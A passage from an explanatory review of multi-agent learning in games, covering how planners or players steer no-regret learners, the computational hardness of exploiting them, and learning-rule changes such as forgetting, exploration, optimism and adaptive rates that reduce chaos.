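| Adapts to the agents | 87%, 10.5 | 99%, 6.1 |

The plan for fast learners usually failed with slow ones, while the plan for slow learners overpaid fast ones.

Another experiment included greedy agents that learned more slowly when the planner paid them well, so that they could earn more in total. These agents behaved normally until payments passed a threshold, so small payments couldn't expose them. Each of the ten agents could be one of three types, giving 59,049 possible combinations. Payments designed to reveal the types identified them almost perfectly within 30 steps, while random payments, like those in the first step of Canyakmaz and colleagues' method, took more than 300.

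Huang and colleagues also steered agents controlled by neural networks with thousands of parameters, in a stag hunt on a grid. The planner saw only the agents' recent behaviour. Without payments the agents settled on hunting hares, but with payments they learned to chase the stag. This suggests that a planner may not need to see every variable in a large learning system. But the stag hunt is multistable (it has several stable outcomes) rather than chaotic, so these agents would have settled down without the planner, though on hares instead of the stag.

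All these methods assume that the planner knows the agents' payoffs. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) relaxes this assumption by having the planner learn the payoffs from how no-regret agents respond to payments and signals.

### Steering through play alone

A player inside the game can't change the payoff rules, but its behaviour affects the payoffs of a learner's actions. In *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games*, Zhang, Du and Dong (2026) asked when a player can use this influence to move an FTRL learner from any fully mixed strategy to any other. For continuous time, they found two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient.

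The first is that the player has a fully mixed strategy that makes all of the learner's actions earn the same. While the player uses this "neutralising" strategy, the learner's strategy does not change. The second is that small changes to the neutralising strategy can shift the differences between the learner's payoffs in every direction. If the learner has $n$ actions, the matrix that maps the player's strategy to these differences must have rank $n-1$.

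Rock-paper-scissors meets both conditions. Suppose a replicator learner starts at the even mix and the player wants it to choose rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. The player can choose rock 47% of the time, paper 3% and scissors 50% for one unit of time. Rock does best against that mixture, so the learner moves towards rock and arrives almost exactly at the target. The player then switches to the even mix, which holds the learner there.

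A small change to the payoffs can make this impossible. If the learner earns 3 instead of 0 when both choose scissors, rock's payoff equals the average of the payoffs for paper and scissors, minus 1.5 times the probability that the player chooses paper. The player can therefore make rock fall behind that average but can never make it catch up. The only neutralising strategy never uses paper, so it isn't fully mixed and the first condition fails.

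The rock-paper-scissors example has one controller and one learner, whereas the earlier chaotic example had two learners. The controller's moves shift the learner's log-odds by the same amount wherever the learner starts, so an initial error in the log-odds doesn't grow.

For several learners, Zhang, Du and Dong give only sufficient conditions for steering them. In one example, a player with three actions steers three learners who have two actions each. The player can make only two independent adjustments, but their order matters, much as a driver can move a car sideways into a parking space by combining turns with forward and backward motion. In another example, two learners circle as in matching pennies while the player mixes evenly. The player can steer them to any fully mixed state by combining small pushes with this circling.

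The second proof requires only that the learners, when left alone, keep returning close to earlier states. Replicator learners in zero-sum games generally do this even when they are chaotic, so the result may extend to them, although Zhang, Du and Dong don't claim this. The wait for a useful return could be very long.

In control theory, "controllable" means only that some path to the target exists. The player still has to find that path, and following it may take great effort or precision. With two chaotic learners, small errors would grow and throw off any sequence of moves planned in advance, so the player would have to keep measuring and correcting.

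Controlling the learner's strategy doesn't guarantee a profit either. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a replicator learner that starts at the even mix never has regret above $\ln3$. Some fixed action always at least breaks even in hindsight, so the learner's total loss is at most $\ln3$, and the player can never win more than about 1.1 points in total, however long it steers.

### The best plan can be too hard to compute

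When the players' interests aren't directly opposed, steering can raise a player's score much more, but the best plan may be too hard to compute. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) studies a player who knows the payoffs and faces an MWU learner for $T$ rounds. It proves that, for some constant $c>0$, no efficient algorithm can always come within $cT$ points of the best possible total unless P = NP. (P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, which most computer scientists doubt.) The proof turns a version of the travelling salesman problem into a game.

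Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, extended this to a broad class of learners that rarely choose actions with poor past payoffs. The result holds even if the player can use mixed strategies. Their proof starts from a network of points, some of which are linked. To profit from a point, the player first has to "activate" it, which earns nothing but teaches the learner to choose a matching action. The player can then "harvest" the point for a while. Activating two linked points makes an alarm action attractive to the learner, and the player earns nothing whenever the learner chooses it. To do well, the player therefore has to find many points with no links between them, a problem that is hard to solve even approximately.

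This difficulty arises because there are far too many sequences of moves to try, not because of chaos. The player could simulate exactly how the learner will respond to any given sequence.

The result is also a worst case, based on specially constructed games in which the number of actions grows with the number of rounds. The constant $c$ in the 2026 proof is at most 1/48, so a fast method could still do well without being nearly optimal. In zero-sum games the task is easy if the player can simulate the learner. If the player chooses the best response to the learner's current strategy each round, their total payoff is within the learner's regret bound of the best possible. Assos and colleagues also cite an efficient algorithm for playing against MWU when both sides have only two actions.

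### Manipulators and rival controllers

An agent that reveals its learning rule and current strategy helps manipulators as well as well-meaning planners. Zhang, Du and Dong note that someone who can steer independent routing programs could improve traffic for everyone or create congestion at a chosen place.

Assos and colleagues describe earlier work on repeated auctions in which a seller faces a buyer who uses MWU or a similar rule. The seller can take almost all the value of the trade, more than it could get from a buyer who plans ahead. Low regret doesn't protect the buyer, because regret is calculated with the seller's offers held fixed, and the seller chose those offers to exploit how the buyer learns.

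Developers could also train an AI agent to influence other learners. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), a language-model "shaper" plays repeated games against another language model that treats its opponent as a fixed part of the environment. The shaper updates its parameters only after the other model has updated several times. Its training can therefore reinforce moves that change how the other model learns, even if those moves don't immediately increase the shaper's reward.

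Several controllers can interfere with each other even if they share a goal. In the chaotic two-road example from the previous section, a small deviation from equilibrium is multiplied by −6.28 each day, and the right toll or subsidy cancels it. If two authorities each apply the full correction without knowing about the other, the deviation is multiplied by +6.28, so the traffic is as unstable as it was with no control. To keep it stable, their combined correction has to be within about 16% of the right size. If the authorities also adjust their policies in response to each other, they become part of the learning system they are trying to control.

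Some controllers have opposing goals. *Regulation of Rumor Propagation via (Multi-Leader) Stackelberg Graphon Games* (2026) models two organisations that each reward people for spreading the news it prefers. The model assumes that the population reaches an equilibrium in response to both policies, so it doesn't show how rival incentives would affect people who are still learning.

In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020), two principals each submit a learning agent to play the prisoner's dilemma, and each agent takes account of how its opponent will learn. A principal might try to outwit the opponent by making its own agent assume that the opponent learns quickly. Even so, mutual cooperation becomes the default outcome of the game between the principals, whereas the ordinary prisoner's dilemma leads to mutual defection. This result depends on the agents being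 transparent to each other, which competing companies might not allow.

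## Can learning rules be changed so that chaos does not arise?

Developers can make chaos less likely by changing how their agents learn, for example by having them forget old payoffs or explore more. Each known remedy works only in some games. Most also have a drawback, because the agents then settle away from Nash equilibrium, learn more slowly or keep cycling.

### Drivers who forget

Under plain MWU, the log-odds of taking road 1 add up the cost differences of every past day. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2023), in *Memory loss can prevent chaos in games dynamics*, studied drivers in the two-road game who lose a fraction $\sigma$ of their log-odds each day. If $z_n$ stands for the log-odds on day $n$,

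$$z_{n+1}=(1-\sigma)\,z_n-a(x_n-b).$$

With $\sigma=0$ this is MWU, and with $\sigma=1$ the drivers react only to the latest costs. The traffic can rest only at the share $\bar x$ that satisfies

$$\bar x=b+\frac{\sigma}{a}\ln\frac{1-\bar x}{\bar x},$$

which lies between the Nash equilibrium $b$ and an even split. The slope of the map there is $1-\sigma-a\,\bar x(1-\bar x)$, so the resting point is stable if

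$$a\,\bar x(1-\bar x)<2-\sigma.$$

Forgetting therefore makes the traffic unstable at a lower value of $a$. For $b=0.4$, the threshold falls from 8.33 without forgetting to 6.14 at $\sigma=0.5$. Just below that threshold, road 1 carries about 42.5% of the traffic instead of 40%. The resting point moves closer to Nash equilibrium as drivers react more strongly, but above the threshold it is unstable.

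What forgetting can prevent is the chaos that comes later. Bielawski and colleagues proved that for large enough $a$, almost every start leads to a two-day cycle if

$$\frac{1-\sigma}{2-\sigma}<b<\frac{1}{2-\sigma}.$$

If $b$ is outside this range, the traffic becomes Li-Yorke chaotic. For $b=0.4$, drivers have to forget more than a third of their log-odds each day to avoid this. One empty day on road 1 can make up for one crowded day only if drivers forget enough, because part of the drop in log-odds then fades by itself.

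The two-day cycle is easy to forecast but bad for the drivers. At $a=50$ and $\sigma=0.5$, iterating the map gives a cycle in which nearly everyone takes road 1 on one day and nobody does on the next. Road 1's share of drivers averages 50%, and the average trip takes 2.08 times as long as at equilibrium. Without forgetting, the average trip in the five-day cycle at the same $a$ takes 1.98 times as long as at equilibrium.

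These theorems assume identical drivers and two roads, and Bielawski and colleagues leave open the question of mixed populations. In other games, forgetting can cause chaos. For example, slight forgetting produced a chaotic attractor in Sato and Crutchfield's rock-paper-scissors game.

### More exploration, fewer connections

A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate $Q_i$ of what each action earns. If action $i$ would have earned $r_i$ in the latest round, the agent updates its estimate and its strategy by

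$$Q_i\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_i+\alpha r_i,\qquad x_i=\frac{e^{Q_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Q_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is the exploration rate. The log-odds between two actions are the difference in their estimates divided by $T$. A Q-learner therefore forgets a fraction $\alpha$ of its log-odds each round and reacts to new payoffs with strength $\alpha/T$. Raising $T$ weakens the reaction, whereas the forgetful drivers above react as strongly as before. In continuous time, apart from a change of speed, this is the forgetting rule that Sato and Crutchfield derived, with $T$ equal to the forgetting rate divided by the intensity of choice.

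In *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024) worked out how much exploration agents need in order to settle when they play two-player games with their neighbours in a network and add up the payoffs. If two neighbours have payoff matrices $A$ and $B$, the size of $A+B^\top$, meaning the most it can stretch a vector, measures how far their interests coincide. Let $I$ be the largest such size in the network. If every pair plays a zero-sum game, $I=0$.

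Hussain and colleagues proved that the continuous-time rule converges to a single resting point if every agent's exploration rate satisfies

$$T>\tfrac12\,I\,d,$$

where $d$ is the largest number of neighbours that any agent has. If all pairs play the same game, $d$ can be replaced by the size of the network's connection matrix $G$, which has a 1 for each pair of neighbours and a 0 for every other pair. This size is never larger than $d$.

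For rock-paper-scissors with tie payoffs $\epsilon_x$ and $\epsilon_y$, $I$ is simply $|\epsilon_x+\epsilon_y|$. Sato and Crutchfield's chaotic attractor had tie payoffs of 0.5 and −0.365, so $I=0.135$, and two agents will settle at any exploration rate above about 0.07. In larger networks, the bound gives these rates:

| Network | 10 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Star, with one agent at the centre | 0.20 | 0.67 |
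| Everyone connected | 0.61 | 6.7 |

Simulations of similar games showed the same pattern. The amount of exploration needed stayed the same as more agents were added to a ring, but grew in proportion to the number of agents when every agent was connected to every other.

Part of this growth occurs because an agent with 99 neighbours adds up 99 payoffs. If agents averaged their payoffs instead, a rate of 0.07 would be enough for a fully connected network of any size, but each agent would react much less to any one neighbour.

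*Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (Hussain and Belardinelli, 2024) found that the number of neighbours also matters more than the number of agents in random competitive games. The calculation is exact only in the limit of very many actions. With 50 agents playing a version of rock-paper-scissors, an exploration rate of about 0.3 was enough to stabilise learning in a ring, while a fully connected network needed a higher rate.

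Designers may not control every connection, but they can often control how many there are, for example by limiting the radio range of a group of robots. Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, studied networks in which each pair of $N$ agents is connected with probability $p$. They showed that with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, the size of $G$ is at most

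$$(N-1)p+\sqrt{2(N-1)p(1-p)L}+\tfrac23L,\qquad L=\ln\frac{2N}{\varepsilon}.$$

The first term is the expected number of neighbours. If this number stays at ten, the 95% bound is about 29 for 200 agents and only 40 for a million. In simulations of rock-paper-scissors with unequal tie payoffs, exploration rates below 2 were enough for learning to succeed with more than 150 agents at $p=0.05$. At $p=0.75$, learning could fail with as few as 25 agents.

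The price of exploration is that agents keep choosing actions they know to be worse. Hussain and colleagues calculated exactly how much an agent at the resting point could gain by switching to its best action:

$$T\Big(\max_i\ln x_i-\sum_ix_i\ln x_i\Big).$$

An agent that explores at $T=0.5$ and chooses the better of two actions 90% of the time could gain 0.11 points per round by always choosing that action. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent at the resting point could gain nothing by changing its play, because the resting point is the even mix, which is also the Nash equilibrium.

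To limit this drawback, Hussain and colleagues start with high exploration rates and repeatedly lower the rate of whichever agent has the most to gain. They stop when learning no longer converges and keep the last resting point. This method brought agents closer to equilibrium in 500 random games on rings of 15 agents, but it needs a central coordinator that can see everyone's strategies.

### Mutation-bias learning

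Most of these guarantees assume that agents respond to expected payoffs. Bauer, West and colleagues (2026), in *Mutation-bias learning*, designed a rule for agents who see only the payoff of the action they actually chose. If an agent plays action $h$ and earns $r\ge0$, it updates the probability of every action $i$ by

$$x_i\leftarrow x_i+\theta\big[r\,(\mathbf 1_{i=h}-x_i)+M(c_i-x_i)\big],$$

where $\mathbf 1_{i=h}$ is 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others. The first term in the bracket reinforces the chosen action. The second, which biologists would call mutation, pulls the strategy towards a fixed mix $c$ with strength $M$. For small steps $\theta$, the rule approximates replicator dynamics with an added pull of $M(c_i-x_i)$.

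Bauer and colleagues proved that in zero-sum games, and in a wider class they call stable games, suitable choices of $M$ and $\theta$ bring the agents as close as desired to Nash equilibrium. With probability one, the agents return to its neighbourhood infinitely often, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they stay there.

The researchers compared mutation-bias learning with three other rules in rock-paper-scissors and its extensions to five and nine actions. All four rules worked with three actions, but with nine only mutation-bias learning reliably approached the equilibrium, after about 900,000 rounds. The researchers acknowledge that the other rules might have worked with different settings. In matching pennies, mutation-bias learning was the slowest, and the other rules were 1.2 to 2 times as fast.

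All four failed in a three-player version of matching pennies. Player 1 wants to match Player 2, who wants to match Player 3, who wants to differ from Player 1. With stakes of one point, small deviations from the even mix grow at a rate of $\tfrac12-M$ under the noise-free version of mutation-bias learning. The agents would therefore need $M$ above 0.5 for these deviations to shrink, but the test used 0.05. Such a strong pull would make agents play worse in other games. If $c$ is an even mix of two actions, an agent would choose an action that is one point worse 19% of the time at $M=0.5$, compared with 2.4% at $M=0.05$.

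The players in this test seemed to approach a regular cycle instead of becoming chaotic. Czechowski and Piliouras (2023), in *Non-chaotic limit sets in multi-agent learning*, give a reason to expect this. They proved that continuous-time FTRL can't have a chaotic attractor if each player has two actions and is affected by at most one other player, whatever the payoffs and number of players. Their theorem doesn't cover mutation-bias learning, and it doesn't guarantee that the players settle.

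### Optimistic updates

Optimistic MWU replaces the latest payoffs $v_t$ in the update with

$$2v_t-v_{t-1}.$$

An agent using optimistic MWU assumes that the latest change in payoffs will happen again. In *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism*, Cheung and Piliouras showed that this assumption reverses MWU's effect on volume. In zero-sum games, plain MWU expands a cloud of cumulative payoffs, while the optimistic version contracts it.

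The $xy$ game shows why this helps. Two players who take plain gradient steps of 0.1 get 37% further from equilibrium on every turn around it, because each responds to a position that the other is already leaving. If both use the optimistic correction, the squared distance is eventually multiplied at each step by

$$\frac{1+\sqrt{1-4h^2}}{2}\approx1-h^2,$$

so at $h=0.1$ they get 27% closer on every turn.

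The correction has the opposite effect when the players want the same thing. If both want $xy$ to be large, plain steps shrink the area of a set of starting points by a factor of $1-h^2$ each round, while optimistic steps soon expand it by a factor of about $1+h^2$. Cheung and Piliouras proved that optimistic MWU is Lyapunov chaotic in coordination games. Bielawski and colleagues point out that these results don't establish Li-Yorke chaos or positive topological entropy.

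A developer who wants contraction therefore has to know whether the agents will mostly compete or cooperate. Even with contraction, the agents may not settle.

### Learning rates that adapt or shrink

Agents could also adjust their learning rate as they learn. An early method called "win or learn fast" has an agent take larger steps when it is losing. This stabilises learning in games with two players and two actions, but the agent needs to know an equilibrium strategy in advance.

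Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues (2023), in *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates*, tested a related idea in the two-road game. Their drivers set their reaction strength by

$$a_{n+1}=g\Big(\frac1{n+1}\sum_{i=0}^n a_i(x_i-b)\Big).$$

The average inside $g$ measures how much worse road 1 has been than road 2. Choosing a $g$ that is largest at zero makes drivers take small steps when one road has clearly been better, to avoid overshooting, and large steps when the roads have been about equal.

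Unfortunately, the log-odds stay bounded here too, so the roads always end up about equal on average and the reaction strength converges to $g(0)$, its highest value. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues proved that the traffic is Li-Yorke chaotic if the roads differ and the lowest reaction strength that $g$ allows is high enough. The average share on road 1 still converges to $b$.

With an adaptive rate, as with a fixed one, Li-Yorke chaos can coexist with a cycle that attracts many starting points. Adapting can even lead to chaos where a fixed rate does not. In one simulation with $b=0.4$ and a starting share of 0.2, adaptive drivers with a limiting reaction strength of 26.85 ended up on a chaotic attractor, while drivers with a fixed reaction strength of 26.85 settled into a regular cycle.

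The theorem doesn't cover learning rates that shrink to zero, such as $\epsilon=1/\sqrt n$, which eventually stabilise the two-road game if demand is fixed. For $b=0.4$, this takes about nine years with a demand of 475 and almost 4,000 years with a demand of 10,000. A rate that shrinks much faster, such as $1/n^2$, can leave drivers stuck away from equilibrium because their future adjustments add up to too little to reach it.

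Shrinking the learning rate helps even less in games where chaos doesn't come from large steps. In zero-sum rock-paper-scissors with unequal tie payoffs, smaller steps only bring MWU closer to replicator dynamics, which can be chaotic. If $\eta=1/\sqrt t$ in round $t$, the players cover about $2\sqrt t$ units of continuous time in $t$ rounds. With a Lyapunov exponent of 0.049, a small gap between two runs would still grow a thousandfold in about 5,000 rounds. Agents with very small learning rates also respond slowly if the game changes.

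### No rule reaches equilibrium in every game

As Leonte and colleagues recount, Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no learning rule in which players ignore each other's payoff functions reaches Nash equilibrium in every game. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (2023), Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues considered continuous, deterministic rules that take the players' current mixed strategies to their next ones. They proved that for some games no such rule leads to Nash equilibrium from every starting point, even if it uses everyone's payoffs.

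Their argument uses a game whose Nash equilibria form a closed loop, while the space of all mixed strategies has no holes. Roughly speaking, a learning rule that led from every starting point to the loop, with no other lasting behaviour, would have to tear a hole in that space. This game is exceptional, because small changes to its payoffs break the loop. But Milionis and colleagues also proved a version of the result for approximate equilibria, which holds across a range of payoffs as long as the approximation is required to be close enough.

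The theorem doesn't make chaos inevitable, because players can fail to reach equilibrium without being chaotic. They may follow a regular cycle, for example, and agents that never change their strategies are perfectly predictable. The theorem also doesn't rule out convergence in particular classes of games, such as zero-sum games, or low average regret in all games. Q-learners with enough exploration converge in every network game, but the point they reach may be far from a Nash equilibrium, so this result is consistent with the theorem.

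### Other developers' agents

A developer can choose a learning rule only for its own agents. The exploration bounds have to hold for every agent in the network, and Bauer and colleagues tested mutation-bias learning only in groups where every agent used the same rule.

Changing one agent's learning rule is sometimes enough to stabilize learning. In matching pennies, if one player follows replicator dynamics and the other does too but also explores at rate $T$, small deviations from equilibrium still die out, but half as fast as if both players explored.

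A single developer may have little effect in a large population. In the chaotic two-road example used for the toll, drivers who hardly react to costs can stabilise the equilibrium only if they make up at least about 73% of the traffic.

Other developers would have a reason to copy this rule, because while the traffic swings back and forth, drivers who hardly react do better on average than those who keep switching to yesterday's emptier road. Exploration creates the opposite incentive, since the agent above that could gain 0.11 points per round by always choosing its best action would benefit from exploring less, as long as the other agents explored enough to keep learning stable.
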